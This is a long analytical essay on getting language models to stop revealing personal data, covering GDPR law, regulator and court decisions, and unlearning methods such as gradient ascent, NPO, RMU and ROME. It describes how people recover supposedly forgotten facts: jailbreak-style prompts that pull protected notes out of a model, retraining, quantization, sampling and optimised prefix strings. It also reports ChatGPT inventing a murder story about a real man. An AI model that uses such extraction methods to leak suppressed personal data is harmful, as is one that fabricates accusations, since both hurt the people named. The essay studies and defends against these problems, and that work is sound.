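A note of this kind usually contains what it is supposed to hide. One sample note from Wang and colleagues gives a woman's home address and email address and asks the model to keep them secret. When the researchers used well-known tricks for making chatbots ignore their rules, GPT-4o still kept the secret more than 87 per cent of the time, which leaves a failure rate of up to 13 per cent. A model may never have learned about an obscure pharmacist's conviction in 2009, but a note telling it to hide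 the conviction gives it that fact every time someone asks about her.

Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping their list of forbidden facts away from the model until it has written a draft. Software then searches the list for facts that resemble the draft, and a small add-on to the model rewrites the draft if it finds a leak. The method is an output filter with a searchable list, but it handles questions that do not name anyone, such as a test question about the career of the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". On such indirect questions, it reduced leaks by 69.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for RMU, but answers took about a third longer to produce.

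A vaguer instruction would also reveal less. "Do not discuss the legal history of the pharmacist Anna Berg" leaves out the crime and the year. Anyone who extracted the instruction would still learn that there was something to find, and the chatbot could no longer mention a lawsuit she won against her landlord.

For the bribery order, the provider can use a safer instruction that forbids the model to accuse any living person of a crime unless a retrieved page reports it. The instruction names nobody and reveals no secret. It would stop the model from inventing the bribery claim, but not from repeating the claim after reading the blog post, so the provider would still have to keep the post on its list of blocked addresses.

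## Whether silence is enough or the data must leave the model

Filters, retrieval controls and instructions can keep a chatbot from mentioning Anna Berg's conviction, but none of them changes the model's weights. That may not matter under an injunction. If a court forbids a provider to make a statement and its chatbot never makes it, the provider has obeyed, whatever the model learned in training.

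Berg could also ask the provider to erase her data under the GDPR. Suppose the provider responds with a filter that stops the chatbot from ever mentioning the conviction again. If the weights contain personal data about her, the provider still holds that data and may be breaking the law. If they do not, she has little left to complain about. Retraining a large model costs much more than adding a filter, so providers have a strong interest in whether the weights contain personal data. European regulators have had a complaint that raises this question since April 2024 and have not decided it.

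### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it treats storage as a form of processing. A company therefore has duties even for data that it never shows to anybody. Four articles matter here:

- **Article 5(1)(d)** requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
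- **Article 16** gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- **Article 17** gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep it after the person objects. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.
- **Article 18** lets them demand, in certain situations, that a company keep the data but stop using it. Lawyers call this restriction.

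Berg could use the first three against the bribery claim. She was in fact convicted, so for the conviction she has to rely mainly on Article 17.

The accuracy duty in Article 5 requires only reasonable steps. Article 17 is stricter. It takes available technology and cost into account only for the duty to tell other companies about a request, so a provider can't refuse to erase its own data simply because doing so is difficult.

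Article 18 also makes it harder for a provider to argue that silence counts as erasure. A company keeps restricted data in storage without otherwise using it, whereas erasure removes the data. A filter that hides Berg's conviction looks more like restriction.

### The wrong birth date

ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, so he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

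On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The complaint did not name Schrems, but he confirmed to Fortune that he was the complainant (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). The complaint was also about access. Article 15 lets people ask a company what data it holds on them and where the data came from, and noyb said OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data behind ChatGPT's answers. noyb asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

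OpenAI's claim that it had to block either everything about Schrems or nothing is less convincing today, because a second model could check the answers and remove only his birth date. But Schrems had asked for a correction, and a filter removes the wrong date without supplying the right one. A chatbot that looks the date up will usually get it right, although the model's weights may still favour the wrong one.

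The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024 and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in late October 2026.

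### The false murder story

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It said that the boys had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020 and that he was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT invented the crime, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) adds that the age gap between the two boys in ChatGPT's answer was close to the real one. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply.

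On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to the Norwegian authority. By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story because it could search the web, but noyb argued that this was not enough. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) quotes its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli objecting to companies that "hide" false information from users while still processing it internally. noyb argues that the GDPR covers internal data as much as shared data.

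The orders noyb requested do not quite match that argument. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer, which was still stored at a permanent link, and "fine-tune" the model so that it would give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction and suggested a fine. Deleting a stored conversation is simple. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples so that it answers differently, and it may leave much of what the model learned in place. noyb itself says Holmen cannot be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. The authority could therefore grant both of noyb's main requests without deciding whether the weights contained personal data.

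It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to erase. No newspaper had reported the murders, so the story was probably never in the training data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen) argues that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the murders as fact, with a real name and a real town, so the answer Holmen received would probably count. It is less clear whether anything in the model counted as personal data before he typed his question.

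The Irish DPC now leads this case too. On 24 November 2026, noyb still listed it as pending, and the last entry in its log was from June 2025.

### How regulators have dealt with OpenAI so far

One complaint about ChatGPT has ended, but without a ruling. In 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data was not organised by person and that it had no index, like a search engine's, for finding everything about someone. It could search for an exact identifier, but a search for the complainant's email address had found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant did not respond to the DPC's last message, and the DPC closed the case.

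A promise about future training does not change the model already in use. It would also be hard to apply to Berg, because a search for her name finds the novelist, and the most damaging report may call her only "the pharmacist". But a provider can keep such a promise without working out how to remove data from the model's weights, and regulators may well settle for it again.

Italy's data protection authority went further and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) was written the next day, before the court had published its reasons. It notes that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

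### Whether weights contain personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority gave the clearest answer in favour of providers in a July 2024 discussion paper. It held that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers, none of which is on its own information about a particular person. Rights to access, correction and erasure therefore apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model. On this view, a provider that stops its chatbot from mentioning Berg's conviction has done all that the GDPR requires of it after training.

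The head of the authority seems to have abandoned this position less than a year later. On 22 May 2025 he spoke at a hearing in Cologne, where the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW was trying to stop Meta from training its models on users' public posts. According to *AI hot mess*, by the law professor Pesch, he gave up the view that models are not personal data and announced urgent proceedings against Meta. The court let Meta go ahead the next day, and he dropped the proceedings. Pesch relied on two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. The official minutes record that the head of the authority made a statement but not what he said, so the change of mind is credible but not well documented.

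The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, had by then taken a position between the two. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish DPC's request, it rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators must examine each model and may treat it as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

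Berg could test the second risk herself by switching off web search and asking the chatbot what the pharmacist Anna Berg is known for. If it mentions her conviction, the provider can hardly call the risk insignificant. A good output filter would reduce that risk when people use the chatbot, but not when someone has the weights and can run the model without the filter. A provider that keeps its weights on well-guarded servers therefore has a stronger case than one that publishes them.

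The Board also said that if a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the training data or, if no milder measure would be enough and the order is proportionate, the whole model. It would be surprising if an authority ordered the erasure of a model that millions of people use because of one pharmacist's conviction. The opinion lists output filters among the safeguards that can help a company show a "legitimate interest", the legal basis that AI companies commonly rely on when they train on people's data without consent. The company must also have a clearly stated purpose and need the data for it, and people's fundamental rights can still outweigh its interest (Fortune, *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*, 2024). The opinion did not settle whether a filter also satisfies a person's request for erasure.

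### What copyright judges found inside a model

Copyright courts have gone further than privacy regulators in addressing what a model's weights contain. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court I gave its judgment on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA's lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and had made sure that the chatbot did not search the web. The chatbot returned the lyrics with some changes, but they were clearly recognisable.

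OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show how easily a user can do that, it gave the chatbot thirteen riddles, including six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper. Strung together, the answers made lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed thirteen carefully chosen riddles to get a few lines, whereas GEMA's lawyers had simply asked for the lyrics. The lyrics were also too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by chance.

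The court concluded that the models contained copies of the lyrics. OpenAI said its models only reflected patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that nobody could point to a separate record of any song. The judges considered that irrelevant. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards part of the sound, and some image files scatter their information throughout the file. It was enough that the lyrics were fixed somewhere in the model's parameters and that a user could bring them up with a simple question.

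The judges therefore issued two bans, each with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. One forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its chatbot's answers, which a reliable filter could prevent. The other forbids OpenAI to reproduce them in its models. A filter would leave them there, so OpenAI would have to get a licence, withdraw the model or remove the lyrics from it. The case has gone on appeal to the Higher Regional Court of Munich.

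A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided Getty Images v Stability AI the other way. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that its photographs had been used to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. During the trial, it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK, and its claim about the generated images because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model could be an "article" under the law even though it isn't a physical object, but could not be an infringing copy if it had never contained or stored the pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

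The judges in Munich and London had different evidence. GEMA proved that two models could recite particular songs. Getty argued that it was enough for Stability to have copied its photographs while making the model, and did not try to prove that the weights stored them. A court could follow both judgments and hold that a model contains only the works it can reproduce.

A privacy regulator that adopted the same test would have to reject the Hamburg paper's main argument, since the Munich judges did not need to find a separate record. But the regulator would not have to adopt the test. Copyright protects the wording of a song, and nobody owns the fact that Berg has a conviction. A fact is also much shorter than a song, so it is harder to rule out that a model produced it by chance. If a tester asks whether Berg has a criminal record, a model trained on nothing about her can still answer "yes".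 Asking for the crime and the year is more informative. A model that picked at random from 20 crimes and 30 years would get both right about once in 600 answers. If the tested model gets both right most of the time with web search off, it almost certainly learned them in training.

### Whether suppression can count as erasure

Even if the weights contain Berg's conviction, a regulator might accept a filter. The best precedent is delisting by search engines, which European courts have accepted since Google Spain even though the page stays in Google's index. A model provider might argue that it should likewise be allowed to keep the weights.

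But Google has a separate reason to keep the page, because other people may lawfully look for it under other search terms. A provider would need its own reason to keep Berg's conviction in its model. It might argue that the model needs the case to answer questions about the history of pharmacy regulation. That argument would be weak in most cases, because most people's old troubles are of no use to anyone else.

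A better argument for filters is that removing data does not guarantee silence. ChatGPT falsely accused Holmen of murder, though its training data probably contained no report of such a murder. If a regulator insisted on removing data instead of filtering, the model might invent another claim about him, while a filter would catch the claim whether the model had learned it or made it up. Filters are also easy to turn off, which matters if an order lasts only a few weeks.

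*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* treats filters as superficial because the information remains in the model. The American scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann make a similar point about copyright in *The Files are in the Computer*, an article the Munich judges cited. They argue that a model that has memorised a text contains it, even if the surrounding software never outputs it.

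The European Commission has proposed a compromise for "special categories" of data, such as health data, in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the draft of a new Article 9(5) of the GDPR. AI companies would have to try not to collect such data, and they would have to remove any they still found in a training set or a model. If removal took "disproportionate effort", they could leave the data there but would have to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's explanation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of memorised data that a company could remove only by re-engineering the model.

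The draft thus assumes that a model can contain personal data, contrary to the Hamburg paper, and allows suppression only as a fallback. That fallback could easily become the norm, since a provider can usually argue that re-engineering a large model for one person is disproportionate. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, recommends treating these duties as lasting for the whole life of a system. A provider might then have to reconsider removal each time it trains a new version, which is when removal is easiest.

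The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, information would not count as personal for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. OpenAI could then have argued that its unsorted training data was not personal, although the argument would be weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about people by name. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states' governments kept the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

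They did support a new article that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems. noyb's *AI* had attacked a leaked draft of it in September as "digital expropriation". The article could make it harder for Berg to show that a provider trained on her data unlawfully, which is one of the grounds for erasure. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) warns that every line can still change in the negotiations that follow.

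Even if the Commission's rule on removal survives, it will not cover Berg's conviction, because the GDPR deals with criminal records in a separate article from the special categories. Someone whose illness a model had memorised could demand removal of that information or, failing that, its suppression, while Berg would still have to argue from the general wording of Article 17.

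## Removing a fact from the weights

If a court or regulator decides that a filter is not enough, the provider has to change the model itself. The most thorough method is to remove every document about Anna Berg's conviction from the training data and train a new model on the rest. The cheaper methods are all attempts to approximate that retrained model.

### Training again without the data

Training is partly random, so two runs on the same documents give different weights. The September 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues therefore defines exact unlearning as producing each possible set of weights with the same probability as training without the deleted documents would. It is not enough for the unlearned model and a retrained one to agree on a list of test questions.

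Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of processor time. Even at $2 an hour, repeating that training to remove one pharmacist's conviction would cost more than $60 million. A provider could instead divide its data into parts, train a separate model on each part and retrain only the model whose part contained the deleted document. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers even this prohibitively expensive for language models.

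Retraining a model may not remove all information about the conviction. The provider has to find every document that reveals it, including those that don't name Berg, and a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from other facts.

A test called MUSE gives some idea of how well a model can answer questions about articles left out of its training. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that a model trained on a set of BBC news articles scored 64 out of 100 on questions about them, while a model trained without them scored 32. The score counts the words an answer shares with the right one, so part of the 32 comes from guesses, and some probably comes from other articles about the same events.

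### Finding out what a model has learned about someone

Before removing anything, the provider needs to know whether the model learned about the conviction. *What Should LLMs Forget?* introduced WikiMem, a method for checking this. It uses more than 5,000 sentence templates to express 243 kinds of fact about people from the database Wikidata, including "occupation", "spouse" and "convicted of".

Suppose that Berg's crime was forgery. The tester fills in a template to get "Anna Berg was convicted of forgery" and calculates how improbable the model considers the sentence:

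S(h, v) = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

Here h is the person, v is the value under test ("forgery"), w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the sentence, and p is the probability that the model gives each word after the words before it. A low S means that the model expected the sentence. But it might expect the same of anybody with a similar name, so WikiMem compares Berg with invented names such as "Anna Gerb", written h′:

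score(h, v) = average of S(h′, v) − S(h, v)

The published formula also compares each name with "this person", but those terms cancel out at the setting the study used. The tester repeats the calculation with 100 other values, such as arson and perjury. If forgery gets the highest score, WikiMem counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

The study tested 15 models on 200 people, half of them well known, using 11 wordings for each fact. It covered only occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship, so it doesn't measure how often models memorise convictions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had an average memorisation rate of 38.8 per cent for the well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the others. The rate for the well-known group rose above 80 per cent when a fact counted as memorised if any one wording succeeded. This count seems closer to the European Data Protection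 Board's test, because a user needs only one question that works.

The model may also never have memorised the fact. One Mistral model had memorised none of the tested facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, even though these people were prominent enough to be in Wikidata. A tester could add Berg's occupation and town to the sentence to distinguish the pharmacist from the novelist, but adding such facts lowered the scores in every model.

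### Training in reverse

Ordinary training changes the weights so that each next word in the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse with the text to be forgotten. Used alone it damages the rest of the model, so engineers usually add a penalty for damage. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the combination as:

L(θ) = L_F(θ) + λ · L_R(θ)

The symbol θ stands for the weights. L_F measures how well the model still reproduces the forget set F, which is the text to be forgotten. L_R measures the damage on the retain set R, a sample of text that the model should still handle well. Engineers choose the number λ, and a higher λ protects other knowledge more. Software then adjusts θ in small steps to make L smaller. For gradient ascent,

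L_F(θ) = average over F of log p_θ(y | x)

where x is the beginning of a text, y is its continuation and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y after x.

Let x be "The pharmacist Anna Berg was" and y be "convicted". Suppose the next word can only be "convicted" (50 per cent probability), "born" (30 per cent) or "praised" (20 per cent). The model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. If one step of gradient ascent acted directly on the scores, with a step size of 1, it would add each word's probability to its score and subtract 1 from the score of "convicted". The three scores would change by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The probability of "convicted" would fall to 32 per cent, and "born" would become the most likely word at about 43 per cent.

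A real step changes the weights behind the scores, and the same weights help to produce the scores after other names. Without L_R, "convicted" could become less likely after the name of any pharmacist, or of any Anna. The retain set should therefore include text about the novelist, about other convicted pharmacists and about Berg's own pharmacy. L_R can be the ordinary training loss on that text. It can also be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following quantity for every possible next word w:

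p_θ(w) · log(p_θ(w) / p₀(w))

Here p₀ is the probability in the original model. The total is zero if the model's predictions have not changed.

Gradient ascent also doesn't slow down once it has succeeded. When "convicted" is down to 1 per cent, the next step lowers its score by 0.99, about twice as much as the first step did. This is how the method can ruin a model. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses a different forgetting term:

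L_F(θ) = −(2/β) · average over F of log σ(−β · log r)

In this formula, r is p_θ(y | x) divided by p₀(y | x), which measures how far the probability has fallen. The function σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive number that the engineers choose. The formula multiplies each step of gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. When the probability of "convicted" has fallen from 50 to 1 per cent, r is 0.02. With β set to 1, the multiplier is then about 0.04, so the next step lowers the score by 0.04 instead of 0.99.

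### Disturbing the model's internal signals

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes a particular text. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations differ. RMU, the method that did so well on hazardous biology in the tests by Kim and colleagues, trains the model to produce useless activations for forbidden text. Its two terms are:

L_F(θ) = average over F of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²

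L_R(θ) = average over R of ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

A model processes text in a series of layers. Here h_θ(x) is the list of activations in one chosen layer for the text x, and h₀(x) is the corresponding list in the original model. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. The engineers pick a random direction u and a size c. When a text concerns Berg's conviction, L_F pulls the activations towards c·u, so the later layers receive something close to noise. L_R keeps the activations for other text as they were. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression because the weights may still contain the fact.

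Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to weaken the model's knowledge itself. They average the activations for prompts about a person and subtract the average for prompts about other people to get a direction that distinguishes that person. A temporary add-on shrinks each activation's component along this direction. They then train a small set of extra weights to have the same effect without the add-on.

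They tested the method with indirect questions, such as those that used an alias or a description instead of the name. Llama 3.1 8B gave information about the person in response to these questions 63.89 per cent of the time before unlearning and 20.15 per cent afterwards. Questions in other languages and long conversations were among the harder cases. The method was also less successful on some other models. A smaller Llama model never gave the person's name, but words associated with that person were about three times as probable as before unlearning.

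This method makes the model forget everything about a person, which is more than Berg's order requires. Part of the training lowers the probability of the name itself, which would affect the novelist as well.

### Editing one association

Model editing changes a single stored association instead of training against a set of texts. It relies on evidence that some layers work a little like a lookup table. The activations for a name go in, and the activations that come out make certain facts about that person more likely. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes one such layer. In simplified form, the change is:

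W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

W is the layer's current table of weights, and W′ is the new table. k is the column of activations for "Anna Berg". Wk is the layer's current output for her, and v is the output the engineers want. kᵀ is k written as a row, so kᵀk is a single number. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v.

To find v, the engineers must choose a new statement for the model to prefer. If the conviction really happened, the new statement would have to be a falsehood or a refusal.

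The edit can also affect other names. By the same formula, the output for a name with activations k′ moves kᵀk′/(kᵀk) times as much as it does for Berg. If that ratio is 0.9 for the novelist, the output for her moves 90 per cent as much. The full method includes a correction that protects other names, but it can hardly distinguish two people with the same name unless the surrounding words differ.

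The old association may also survive elsewhere in the model. Xu and colleagues count an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested the model for traces of that association.

### What the tests measure

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model without a given fact for comparison, so they set up small cases in which they can. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues created 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes how engineers train a model on all 4,000 questions and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Engineers can then compare it with a copy trained only on the remaining authors, which behaves as the first model should if the forgetting worked.

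TOFU's "forget quality" measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the unlearned model resembles that copy. "Model utility" measures performance on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general. Maini and colleagues found no method that unlearned effectively. Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 when the model had to forget two authors, and Mahmood and colleagues have since reported the same figure for 20.

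RWKU, another benchmark from 2024, uses real public figures. *What Should LLMs Forget?* explains that it combines direct and fill-in-the-blank questions with prompts designed to trick the model. Real people are closer to Berg's case than an invented author is, but RWKU has no copy of the model trained without text about them, and celebrities are poor substitutes for a pharmacist whom few documents mention.

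MUSE requires models to forget either news articles or the Harry Potter novels. It measures whether a model can continue the passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and how much other knowledge it has kept. It also tests statistically whether the passages still look like training data. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* gives these results for the news articles. EASE is the paper's own method, and SimNPO is a later version of NPO.

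| Model | Passages recited | Questions answered | Other knowledge kept | Statistical trace (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | −98.7 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.1 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 | 108.9 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 97.7 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 50.1 | 72.9 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 | 31.1 |

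After gradient ascent, the model recited nothing because the method had destroyed it. The models treated with NPO and EASE came close to the retrained model on questions about the articles, but both lost other knowledge. A trace far below zero means the articles still look like training data, while a trace near 100 means they look less familiar than articles the model has never seen. An expert could infer from a trace near 100 that somebody had removed the articles.

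Removal does the most damage to closely related knowledge. In the book test, the model has to forget the novels but keep what fans have written about them on a wiki. The score for the wiki material fell from 69 to 58 with EASE, to 24 with NPO and to less than 1 with RMU. Removing Berg's conviction might similarly damage what the model knows about the rest of her career, or about other trials from the same year.

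### How forgotten facts came back

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a strict definition of removal. Suppose Berg had been convicted in 2010 instead of 2009. If unlearning has removed the year, the weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the weights and the year must be zero.

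Researchers have tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. In one test, they made Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of major twentieth-century events, retrained it on 628 of the questions and tested it on the other 157. Knowing the date of one event helps little with the date of another, so correct answers had to come mostly from information left in the weights. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a penalty for damaging the model, RMU, and training on wrong answers. With each method, the retrained model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining.

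If a provider handles many privacy requests with one method, somebody who had the weights and knew a few dozen of the forgotten convictions could train the model on them and perhaps recover Berg's conviction.

Deeb and Roger also trained the model on random birthdays and then tried to remove them. Retraining recovered less than 35 per cent of the accuracy with two of the methods, but much more with RMU. Facts that a model has only recently learned may be easier to remove, so success in removing facts about TOFU's invented authors may exaggerate how well a method would work on facts from an old newspaper report.

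Forgotten facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. Providers often compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods that penalise damage to the model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models kept 21 per cent of the forgotten knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after compression to 4 bits per weight.

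The reason is rounding. Compression to N bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, then the rounding step Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3, so compression cancels the change. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that larger changes survived compression better but could damage general performance.

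Researchers have since made progress on this problem. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge when models are compressed to 8 or 4 bits, though they lose some general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorisation on both MUSE tests after compression to 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports improving the gap between kept and forgotten knowledge by up to 8 per cent over an earlier remedy.

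Information can remain in a model even when compressing the model doesn't recover it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that compression alone recovered little, but recovered more when combined with other techniques that use the weights. With one unlearning method, longer unlearning made the model's ordinary answers look better while the researchers recovered more and more of the forgotten information. The settings that seemed to resist recovery tended to damage the whole model.

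A user of a hosted chatbot can't retrain or compress it, but may be able to recover a suppressed fact without doing either. Researchers often test a model by always taking its most probable word, while chatbots usually sample from several probable words. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which ordinary sampling brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. If "convicted" is still the second most probable word to follow Berg's name after unlearning, the researchers' test will miss it, but some users will still read about her conviction.

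### Whether the recovery tests are fair

A recovery test can go wrong by teaching the model the facts the test is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors also rose, though its training had included nothing about them. Patterns in the questions must have helped it guess.

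They raised a similar objection to attacks that place a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens in front of a question. Such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information. The attack they examined had achieved nearly 55 per cent accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions, and specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore have contained the answers. They also optimised a string on a model deliberately trained on the test questions, then used it on an ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. An attack that worked on multiple-choice questions could achieve little when the model had to write out its answer.

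These criticisms weaken some claims of recovery more than others. Deeb and Roger used random birthdays to check whether retraining accidentally taught the model the facts being tested. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, little better than guessing among four answers. Their result for historical dates has no such comparison, because no version of Llama 3 was trained without historical text, but it is hard to see how a model could work out hundreds of other dates from the date of one event. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, recommends giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. If the unlearned model improves faster, it probably still contained some of the information.

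### Hundreds of requests, and then a new model

A provider would have to remove facts about many people from the same model. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that a series of deletions damages a model more than the same deletions carried out separately, even when the model forgets equally well. Each deletion partly erases the facts targeted by later ones, so later rounds push down probabilities that are already low. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simpler models, warns that a guarantee for one deletion does not cover a long series.

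In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues tested up to 300 deletion requests in a row. For each request, their own method skips text that earlier requests covered, chooses a gentler or harsher form of unlearning, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after all 300. The first two scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model resembles one that never saw the deleted text, so a ruined model scores 0 for forgetting too. PISCES is an editing method, and ALKN is the method from *Adaptive Localization*.

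| Method | Forgetting | Retained text | General knowledge (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the deleted text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| PISCES | 0 | 0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| ALKN | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

A model would score about 25 per cent on the general knowledge test by guessing. FIT avoided a collapse to that level, but it lowered the mathematics score of a larger model, Qwen3 14B, from 84.8 to 74.3. In the first years after the Google Spain ruling, Google received more than 14,000 delisting requests a month, so 300 requests is fewer than it received on an average day.

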